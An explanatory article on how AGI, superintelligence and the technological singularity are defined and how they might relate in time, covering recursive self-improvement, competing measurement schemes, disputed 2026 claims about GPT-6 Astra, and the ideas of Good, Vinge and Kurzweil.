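# AGI, Superintelligence and the Singularity: How the Milestones Relate and Which Must Come First

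## What are AGI, superintelligence and the singularity?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), artificial superintelligence (ASI) and the technological singularity are three possible milestones in the development of artificial intelligence (AI). An AGI is an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. An ASI is an AI system that far exceeds humans across virtually all cognitive domains, so a program that beats everyone at one board game does not qualify. The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes so fast or strange that earlier patterns and predictions fail.

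These definitions leave open questions that may affect which milestone comes first. Authors disagree about whether the bar for AGI is an average human or an expert, which tasks count, and how far above humans an ASI has to be. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts AGI at the level of the median human and ASI above what large, well-coordinated groups of human experts can do. "Singularity" is defined even more loosely, with meanings that range from the strict mathematical sense of growth that reaches infinity at a finite date to something like "very fast change".

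The terms are fairly recent. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on future arms races, used "artificial general intelligence" for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". The phrase spread from a different source. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin wanted a better book title than "Real AI", that the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and that he heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates his popularising of the term to 2007. The usual reference for "superintelligence" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains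 in practically every field", and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made a similar definition standard. He allowed for living brain tissue as well as computers, but the "artificial" in ASI narrows the idea to machines.

### Levels of ability and a period of history

AGI and ASI are properties of a system, so a laboratory could in principle test whether a particular program has either one. The singularity is something that would happen to a civilisation and its technology, and people would recognise it, if at all, from growth rates and failed forecasts. Calling an AI model "the singularity" would confuse a possible cause with its effect, like calling a steam engine "the Industrial Revolution".

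Questions about order compare dates, and a level of ability has a date only in the sense that someone first builds a system at that level on a particular day. "AGI will come before the singularity" therefore means that someone will build the first AGI before the period of runaway change begins. Neither date is precise, because the first depends on where one sets the threshold for AGI, and people tend to decide when a historical period began by looking back on it.

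Talk of "levels" also assumes that intelligence can be ranked. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) objects that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to place every intelligent agent on a single dimension without discussing intelligence at any length. Genewein and colleagues do offer a ranking, based on the Legg-Hutter score, which measures an agent's average performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. On that score, intelligence forms a continuum, with AGI somewhere along it and ASI well above AGI.

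The score resolves only part of Müller's objection. Genewein and colleagues use it as a guide to thinking and set no numerical threshold. They expect real systems to have a jagged capability profile, with superhuman, ordinary or poor performance depending on the task, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things already. An average can put two systems at the same level even if one is excellent at AI research and the other is very poor at it. That difference could matter more than the level in determining which milestone leads to which.

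### The processes between the milestones

Three more terms describe how AI might get from one milestone to another. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The word "self" is slightly misleading, because no program has to rewrite its own code. Genewein and colleagues also count AI that produces or selects training data for the next generation of models as recursive self-improvement, and they think this is plausibly happening already.

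An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that AI progress keeps accelerating for a time. Weak or short-lived recursive self-improvement would not count as an explosion.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to ASI, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The term doesn't imply any particular mechanism. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, notes that a sudden takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement, because ordinary work by human engineers might produce a big enough jump. Conversely, the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts a slow takeoff but still considers an intelligence explosion very likely.

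### The popular sequence

Put these terms in a row and they make a story that many people know in some form:

AGI → recursive self-improvement → ASI → singularity

In Müller's account, AI research first produces systems with human-level intelligence. Those systems can then develop AI that surpasses the human level, and these superintelligent systems quickly improve themselves or build even more intelligent ones. This turning point is the singularity, after which the development of AI is out of human control and hard to predict.

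The core of the argument goes back to a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Müller quotes. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

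Accounts of the intelligence explosion differ on whether superintelligence triggers it or results from it, a difference that summaries tend to omit. In Good's account, the machine already far surpasses every human before the explosion starts. In AISafety.info's account, the explosion brings AI to superintelligence. In Müller's, human-level systems build superintelligent ones, which then continue the improvement.

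Each arrow is also open to dispute, including the one from AGI to recursive self-improvement. The loop might start earlier, with what AISafety.info calls a "seed AI", a system that is not yet an AGI but can program well enough to set off the process. Or AGI might arrive and the loop might stay weak. Training runs and experiments would still take time, chips, energy and money even if AI systems did all of the research, and Genewein and colleagues expect these constraints to dampen any explosion.

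Recursive self-improvement could begin and still not reach ASI. Repeated loops often level off, and Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Models can also get worse when developers repeatedly train them on their own output. Optimising hard against a test will also exploit the test's flaws, and then nobody knows whether the new system is better or has merely learned to score well. ASI might also come without much recursion. Genewein and colleagues describe three other routes to it: continued scaling of present methods, a new kind of algorithm, and very large groups of cooperating AI agents. They treat all four routes as compatible and possibly simultaneous.

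Whether ASI would lead to a singularity depends largely on the shape of the growth curve. Only hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, reaches infinity at a finite date. In finite natural systems, something normally slows growth long before that point, and the curve bends into an S. No one knows at what point AI-driven research would slow. Genewein and colleagues add that an ASI would not be omnipotent, since it too would face physical and computational limits. It is easier to argue that ASI would lead to a singularity in the looser sense, because a long period of steep growth before the slowdown might be enough to make everyone's predictions fail.

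In 2020 Müller judged that nobody had examined the assumptions behind this story in detail. The 2026 DeepMind report examines them much more closely, but it mostly lists open research questions about how strong each obstacle will be.

### Three meanings of "must come first"

Suppose somebody says that AGI must come before ASI. The sentence can mean at least three things, and they need different kinds of support.

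The claim that AGI must come before ASI may be a claim about definitions. If an exam has a pass mark of 50 and a distinction mark of 80, every student who gets a distinction has also passed, by definition, but a student who scores 85 reaches both marks at the same moment. The same is true of ASI and AGI if "AGI" means *at least* human-level general ability, as in Gubrud's "rival or surpass". Genewein and colleagues similarly define an ASI as an artificial general intelligence with superhuman abilities. On such definitions every ASI is an AGI, but it does not follow that a merely human-level AGI will come first, or that there will be any gap between the two.

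A definition can also remove the question of which comes first by treating AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University website, uses both terms for an intellect far beyond humans.

Or the claim may be that one milestone comes before another because it causes it, as heavy rain causes a cellar to flood. Supporting this kind of claim requires looking at the mechanism, which for AI means how much an AGI could contribute to building its successor. Good's argument is causal in this sense, and so is the whole popular sequence.

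Finally, the claim that one milestone must come first may only be about dates. A household's newspaper may arrive before its milk, but the milk would still come if the newspaper were cancelled. Similarly, if a forecaster gives an earlier year for AGI than for ASI, we can't tell from the dates alone whether the forecaster thinks AGI leads to ASI. "Must" is too strong for a claim about dates, and "will probably" would be enough.

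### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Causal claims can also be ambiguous about whether a condition is necessary or sufficient. A condition is *necessary* if the outcome cannot happen without it, and *sufficient* if it guarantees the outcome. Buying a ticket is necessary for winning a lottery but not sufficient, since most people who buy one win nothing. Heavy rain on an open lawn is sufficient for wet grass, but it isn't necessary, since a sprinkler would also wet it. Calling something a prerequisite means only that it is necessary.

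"AGI is a prerequisite for ASI" means that there will be no ASI unless there has been an AGI. "AGI is sufficient for ASI" means that ASI will follow once AGI exists. Either claim could be true without the other. If AGI existed for a century and nothing more powerful ever appeared, it could still be a prerequisite for ASI, but it would not be sufficient. If ASI could also have arisen another way, AGI could still be sufficient for it, but it would not be a prerequisite.

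Bostrom's 1998 paper has a section headed "Once there is human-level AI there will soon be superintelligence". That is a sufficiency claim with a deadline attached. He expected a feedback loop in which AIs help to build better AIs, and he thought some gain would come even without one. If software stood still and processors doubled in speed every eighteen months, a human-level AI would think twice as fast after eighteen months and eight times as fast after four and a half years. Bostrom called the result "weak superintelligence", an intellect with roughly human abilities at a much higher speed. (Whether speed alone should count as ASI is one of those questions about thresholds.)

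Bostrom's argument is about whether AGI is sufficient for superintelligence, not whether it is *necessary*. On his argument, AGI is sufficient only if hardware keeps improving or research keeps making progress. He predicted only that superintelligence would soon be technologically *feasible*. He treated whether people would then choose to build it as a separate question, and was fairly confident that they would, for profit and military advantage.

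A sufficiency claim also doesn't imply a date. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. This is consistent with his "soon", which is measured from the arrival of human-level AI.

The claim that a singularity requires ASI is also distinct from the claim that ASI would cause one, and either could be true while the other is false. Someone might expect large numbers of human-level AIs to speed up technology beyond all prediction, and so reject the first claim, while agreeing that an ASI would certainly have the same effect. Someone else might hold that only an ASI could cause such a break with the past, but doubt that it would.

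## Where do researchers draw the lines for AGI and ASI?

Whether AGI must come before ASI depends partly on where each begins, and researchers draw both lines in quite different places. For AGI, they also disagree about what to measure. Some look at the paid work a system can do, some at its scores on tests of mental ability, and others at how efficiently it learns something new.

### AGI as paid work

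OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) separates this into two requirements, valuable work and autonomy. A system that prepared excellent company accounts but needed an accountant to check every figure would do valuable work without being very autonomous.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition but note that it leaves unclear which tasks count and what "most" means. Suppose a system outperforms people at 70% of computer work, measured by pay, and at no other work, such as nursing, plumbing or cooking. It meets the definition if only computer work counts, but not if all work counts and computer work makes up half of all pay, because it then outperforms people at only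 35% of the total.

The threshold also depends on prices. If machines take over bookkeeping and it becomes almost free, bookkeeping makes up a smaller share of the economy's value and the remaining human work makes up a larger one. A system could therefore get closer to the threshold and later fall further from it without becoming less capable.

### AGI as a series of levels

*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems on how well and how widely they perform instead of drawing a single line. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the grades. An "Emerging" system (Level 1) performs about as well as an unskilled person. A "Competent" system must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms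 everyone.

A system can reach any of these levels narrowly or generally. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the grammar checker Grammarly as a narrow Expert. Morris and colleagues classed the general-purpose chatbots of the time as Emerging AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) observes that Competent AGI is the level closest to what most people had previously meant by "AGI".

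The word "skilled" makes a big difference, but other people tend to leave it out when they describe the scheme. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the thresholds as the share of people a system outperforms. Genewein and colleagues set their own line for AGI at the median human and equate it with Competent AGI. But the median human cannot translate Portuguese into Japanese at all, so a program could beat that standard with a few correct phrases. To match the median among people who can, it would have to translate about as well as a working translator.

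### AGI as an exam

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at using them. The paper tests for this in ten domains, from general knowledge to speed, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10% of the score, and an AI must score 100% to count as AGI.

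Each domain consists of smaller abilities that are scored separately. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction counts for 4%, deduction and understanding other people's mental states count for 2% each, and planning and working out an unstated rule from feedback count for 1% each.

On this exam, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Both models got zero for long-term memory storage, which includes remembering today what someone told you yesterday. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they were still the only ones on the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues in August 2026, so newer models have no official score.

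*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging because great strength in one domain can hide the complete absence of another. This is a good reason to distrust scores below 100%. A system that scores 90% might have ten small weaknesses, or it might be flawless in nine domains and unable to form lasting memories. But the objection doesn't affect the AGI threshold, since a system can't reach 100% with any of the abilities missing.

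A system could also pass the exam without meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter, or meet that definition without passing the exam. Hendrycks and colleagues test general abilities and leave out specialised professional knowledge and physical skills. They describe their target as human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". A system might score 100% and still know too little tax law to replace a tax lawyer, or it might replace many office workers while failing the memory questions.

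### AGI as learning

ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests of machine intelligence, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn anything a person can learn, as efficiently as a person does. This definition is based on learning rather than on work or accumulated ability, so a program that had mastered every existing card game would still fall short if it needed a million practice hands to learn a new one that people pick up in ten minutes.

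Some definitions place AGI far above an ordinary adult and close to superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues describe "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", or TED-AI, which matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes weak, partial and full AGI. Full AGI performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, without help or oversight.

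### Where superintelligence begins

In his 2014 book, Bostrom kept close to his 1998 definition of superintelligence but distinguished three forms. A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing group or individual. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

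Only the quality form requires a mind that can think thoughts no human could. Running a human-level AGI on much faster hardware might make it a speed superintelligence, and running a million well-organised copies of it might create a collective one. The distance from AGI to ASI therefore depends on the form of superintelligence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends dropping the term "AGI" and keeping "superintelligence". It argues that AI systems acquire abilities at different times, so there is no clear point at which they become AGI, and a system could threaten national security yet not qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes. It defines superintelligence as systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks", but "vastly" and "virtually all" are as vague as anything in the definitions of AGI. A system far beyond every proposed threshold may be easier to recognise,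 but one only somewhat beyond them would still be hard to classify.

Genewein and colleagues offer a more concrete marker. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field, who spend ten years on a single problem. It would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less, and across virtually all tasks of human interest.

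The experts in this thought experiment have only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, the human standard would keep rising as better tools made people more capable. In the extreme case, the experts could build an ASI and ask it to solve the problem, so no machine could ever count as superhuman.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. They think this would set a higher bar, possibly much higher, because people who work with AI might keep contributing something long after it has overtaken them. They rejected the definition partly because its name could wrongly suggest that humans would no longer be needed. Even if humans could add nothing to an ASI's thinking, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

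The United States government is at the other extreme. Infobae reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Officials have until 28 November to propose a legal definition. Until then, the word covers whatever existing federal law counts as AI, including machine systems that make predictions or recommendations for goals that people define, so it would apply to a program that recommends films.

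### A scale with no natural line

Genewein and colleagues consider rough markers enough because the formula for the Legg-Hutter score, their guide to ranking intelligence, creates no sharp steps between levels. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also worked on the DeepMind report, published the score in 2007.

Imagine putting an agent into every environment that a computer could simulate, from noughts and crosses to the management of a shipping company. In each one the agent acts, observes the results and receives numerical rewards. Its score is:

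Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Each simple environment therefore counts for much more than a complex one, but an agent needs to do well in a great variety of environments to score highly.

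If an agent improves from 0.4 to 0.6 in the 10-bit environment and stays the same everywhere else, its score rises by 0.2/1,024, or about 0.0002. An agent can climb the whole scale in small steps like this, and nothing in the formula changes when its score passes the median human's. The only special point is the maximum, which belongs by definition to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. Goertzel likewise told Musser in an interview in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

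Nobody can use the formula to find where AGI begins, either. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program for an environment. The length of that program also depends on the programming language. Theorists often ignore this because switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but Genewein and colleagues concede that it may matter in practice. They also acknowledge the complaint that an average over all computable environments may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in the real world.

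### One system, four verdicts

The definitions differ most clearly in how they classify a system that is much better at some tasks than others. Here is an invented example, Patchwork, with its rank among skilled adults in each of the ten domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues and the scores it might get on their test.

| Domain | Standing among skilled adults | Marks out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Above everyone | 10 |
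| Reading and writing | 95th percentile | 10 |
| Mathematics | Above everyone | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 92nd percentile | 10 |
| Working memory | 90th percentile | 10 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeps nothing between sessions | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 60th percentile, with some invented facts | 7 |
| Visual processing | 30th percentile | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 75th percentile | 10 |
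| Speed | Above everyone | 10 |

For simplicity, this example treats each domain as one task. Patchwork is at or above the median in eight of the ten domains, so it is an AGI by Genewein and colleagues' standard. It also reaches the 90th percentile in six, which makes it an Expert AGI on Morris and colleagues' scale if six out of ten counts as "most".

On the exam, though, Patchwork gets 83% and fails. The table doesn't include enough information to apply OpenAI's charter, so suppose that Patchwork outperforms people at 70% of all paid work, but somebody has to brief it again every morning because it has forgotten the day before. It then meets the condition about valuable work, but it is hard to call it highly autonomous. The same machine therefore passes two of the tests and fails the other two, even if nobody has made a factual error.

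Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on a claim that people do make: that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under a definition based on performance. It failed under definitions based on psychological testing, efficient learning and levels of capability. Under the economic definition, he could not reach a verdict without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so his results are more useful as an example of how definitions can disagree than as a measure of how much they do.

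### How the lines change the gap

Suppose engineers now give Patchwork a lasting memory and repair its vision and recall. It then scores 100% and becomes an AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. By that point it is already better than every human at mathematics, and it may be close to surpassing them at nearly everything else. By Genewein and colleagues' definition, it had already been an AGI, perhaps for years. The interval between AGI and ASI can therefore be long or short for the same system, depending only on which definition of AGI is used.

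In general, the stricter the definition of AGI, the shorter the gap between AGI and ASI. This is especially true of definitions that require every ability, because AGI arrives only when the weakest ability is good enough, and the others keep improving in the meantime. With TED-AI the gap might almost vanish, because a system that matched the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task would need only a much faster computer to become a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

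A stricter definition of *ASI* widens the gap between AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues set the standard at a group of more than 10,000 experts working for ten years, which amounts to over 100,000 years of work. A machine could equal the best living expert in every field and still fall far below that standard. They accept that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their markers for AGI and ASI. A forecast of "five years from AGI to ASI" is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster defines both terms.

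### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

These differences became a public argument in September 2026. At a news conference on 3 September launching OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He said elsewhere, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived".

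Neither of them specified a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Brockman acknowledged in an interview that definitions differ, and Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* says he emphasizes how a system behaves and whether it can learn and adapt. That emphasis is closest to ARC Prize's idea of AGI, so ARC Prize's test is a reasonable place to start.

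The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and make a plan. Humans can solve all of the games. Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, but Astra still loses much of its reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed.

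The choice of harness affects the score more than the model's reasoning effort does. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% is misleading because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

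The usual definitions of AGI don't settle whether the "system" is the model alone or the model together with the software around it, so it is unclear which score is relevant to AGI. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra falls well short of that. But human players don't lose their train of thought between moves, so one could argue that the Provider Adapter harness is the fairer comparison with people.

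The best evidence for the claim is that Astra, with the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize calls this a material milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games are small and closed, behave the same way every time, and have fixed goals, so matching people at learning them is well short of matching people at learning any skill.

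The AGI Society, which supports research on general AI, compared the published evidence on Astra with a long list of proposed tests, beginning with Turing's imitation game. For some tests, it could find evidence only from earlier models. The Society notes that no test of AGI is generally accepted. OpenAI's own results for Astra are uneven, with 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0.

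It also warns against crediting Astra with the achievements of other systems. Within days of these claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of a famous problem about fluid flow, but it attributed the proof to a more capable internal model and used Astra only to formalise and verify it. According to Diario TI, the Society concludes that the published evidence isn't yet enough to say that Astra has reached AGI. This doesn't mean that Astra has failed, because many of the tests haven't been tried on it.

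The consultancy Forrester reached the opposite verdict in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Its analysts applied their August 2025 criteria, which cover learning, collaboration and building tools. They conceded that Astra retains what it learns only for a session and collaborates unreliably. This standard is more lenient than the exam of Hendrycks and colleagues, in which a system that cannot store long-term memories can score at most 90%.

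The researchers Musser interviewed are just as divided. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because generality and level of ability are separate dimensions and those models were already general, if not very good. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, expects a truly intelligent system to learn better than humans from far less reading. Goertzel says Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. He counts this against the claim, though Bostrom thought speed was one way a machine could become superintelligent, if it could do everything a human can.

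Forrester's main complaint is that critics keep moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. Its example is the psychologist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the ten-domain exam, who answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. Marcus and Brundage consider success at eight of them strong evidence of general intelligence, but Forrester thinks several would require something more like a superintelligence. AGI already exists and ASI is still to come if Forrester's definition is right, whereas under Marcus's definition AGI is also still to come, and the first system to reach it may already be close to an ASI.

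## What different things does "singularity" name?

Authors disagree even about what kind of thing the singularity is. They have used the word for a break in human history, a feedback loop in machine design, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, very steep growth, and a date at which an equation gives infinity. These meanings accumulated over about fifty years, as later authors usually added their own without giving up the earlier ones. The same writer may therefore use the word in two senses on one page.

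### Von Neumann's remark

In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article about his friend the mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation they had about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them.

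Ulam gives the subject one sentence, in a paragraph about von Neumann's fear that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. The sentence gives no date or mechanism and doesn't mention computers, although von Neumann had worked on them for years. It is also unclear from the sentence which of the speakers chose the word "singularity". In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer (1957), Ulam says he wrote the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, leaves out Ulam's opening words about a conversation and presents the rest of Ulam's paraphrase as a quotation from von Neumann.

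"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. The function 1/z has an ordinary singularity at zero, where its size grows without limit as z gets closer. Near an essential singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, even within a tiny distance of the point. If the two mathematicians had this in mind, the remark was closer to "anything could happen" than to "growth will become infinite". But Ulam may have used "essential" in its everyday sense.

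### Good's intelligence explosion

Good supplied the mechanism missing from von Neumann's remark, and he developed it before 1965, the date usually given. According to his own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, and its first draft dates from April 1963.

The intelligence explosion is a small part of Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good then turns to the brain, because he thought designers would first need to understand human thought better. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and later ones to be designed entirely by other ultraintelligent machines, on principles he didn't try to guess.

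History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good with the idea, which is fair if "singularity" means an intelligence explosion. But the word appears neither in Good's abstract nor in his famous passage about the explosion. In 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted both Good and John von Neumann. He pointed out that von Neumann's remark used the word, and he credited Good with the essence of the "runaway".

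Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote him often leave out that condition. Kurzweil's quotation stops before it, and so does the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because the argument only describes what would follow once the machine existed.

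### Vinge's superhuman intelligence

Vinge wrote about a "technological singularity" in *Omni* magazine in 1983, but his later essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), became the standard text. In it, he expected technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, which would speed up progress and create still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale. He called this event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

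That account combines a cause, the creation of a superhuman mind, with a consequence, a loss of understanding. The mind's creation could in principle be dated, but the loss of understanding may come gradually and affect some subjects before others. Vinge insisted on the cause, writing that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, in his view, even an enormous technological boom would only produce riches that society never properly absorbed. By this standard, he thought von Neumann had still been talking about "normal progress".

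Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier than building an artificial mind, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. In 1993, he guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His singularity therefore requires superhuman intelligence, but that intelligence doesn't have to be artificial.

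He also distinguished two grades of it. A "weakly superhuman" mind is only faster than a human one, like Bostrom's weak superintelligence. A "strongly superhuman" mind differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He based his guesses about the world after the Singularity on the strong form, the one that makes that world so hard to predict.

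Vinge argued for unpredictability mostly by analogy, comparing the gap between the new minds and humans to the gap between humans and other animals. He also noted that science-fiction writers had begun to feel an "opaque wall" across the future. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* includes a counterargument based on the same analogy. Much simpler creatures survive alongside humans, often to our detriment, by modelling only the human behaviour that matters to them. People might likewise draw a few simple conclusions about minds far above their own. This seems right, and it would make the future less opaque. It would also make it harder to date the point where prediction fails, because some questions would remain answerable long after others had become unanswerable.

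Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. He named calendar years because AI enthusiasts had been promising results "in thirty years" for thirty years. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept that window and called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but he changed his list of routes to superhuman intelligence. Biology no longer had its own entry, and a new one, "Digital Gaia", covered networks of tiny sensors and processors spread through everyday objects.

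He had also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Computers would become very powerful, but their performance would level off because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing them. Nothing would ever wake up, and people would probably remember the period as both a golden age and the end of progress.

### Kurzweil's two dates

For Kurzweil, the Singularity is a future period in which technology changes so quickly, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. His argument rests on the "law of accelerating returns", according to which people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. He puts the doubling time of the rate of progress at ten years and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (Adding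 up a rate that starts at one and doubles every decade gives about 14,800, so his figure is a rough one.)

Kurzweil also writes that the trend is reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. But an exponential curve has no knee, because it grows by the same factor every decade, and the apparent bend moves if you redraw the graph with a taller vertical axis. The shape of the curve therefore can't date the Singularity, and Kurzweil has to choose a level that counts as high enough.

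Kurzweil sets a very high threshold for the singularity. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expects the computing capacity produced each year in the mid-2040s to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He doesn't count the early 2030s because he thinks intelligence won't yet have expanded profoundly enough. In an interview in WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he likewise describes 2045 as the time when humans and machines together will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold.

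His other date, 2029, is for a much more modest milestone. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions*, he says an AI will pass a valid Turing test that year, meaning that judges will be unable to tell its conversation from a person's. He treats this as reaching human-level intelligence. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he has kept 2029 for both human-level intelligence and AGI. The publisher's description of Kurzweil's later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, puts "superintelligent" AI in the 2030s. So he places both AGI and ASI before 2045, the date by which he expects people to have merged with machines and become vastly more intelligent themselves.

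In the same description, the increase by 2045 is *millionfold*. At one doubling a year, a billionfold increase takes ten years longer than a millionfold one. The two figures may measure different things, such as one person's intelligence and a whole civilisation's, but the figure has changed while the date has stayed the same. This makes 2045 look more like a convention than a natural threshold.

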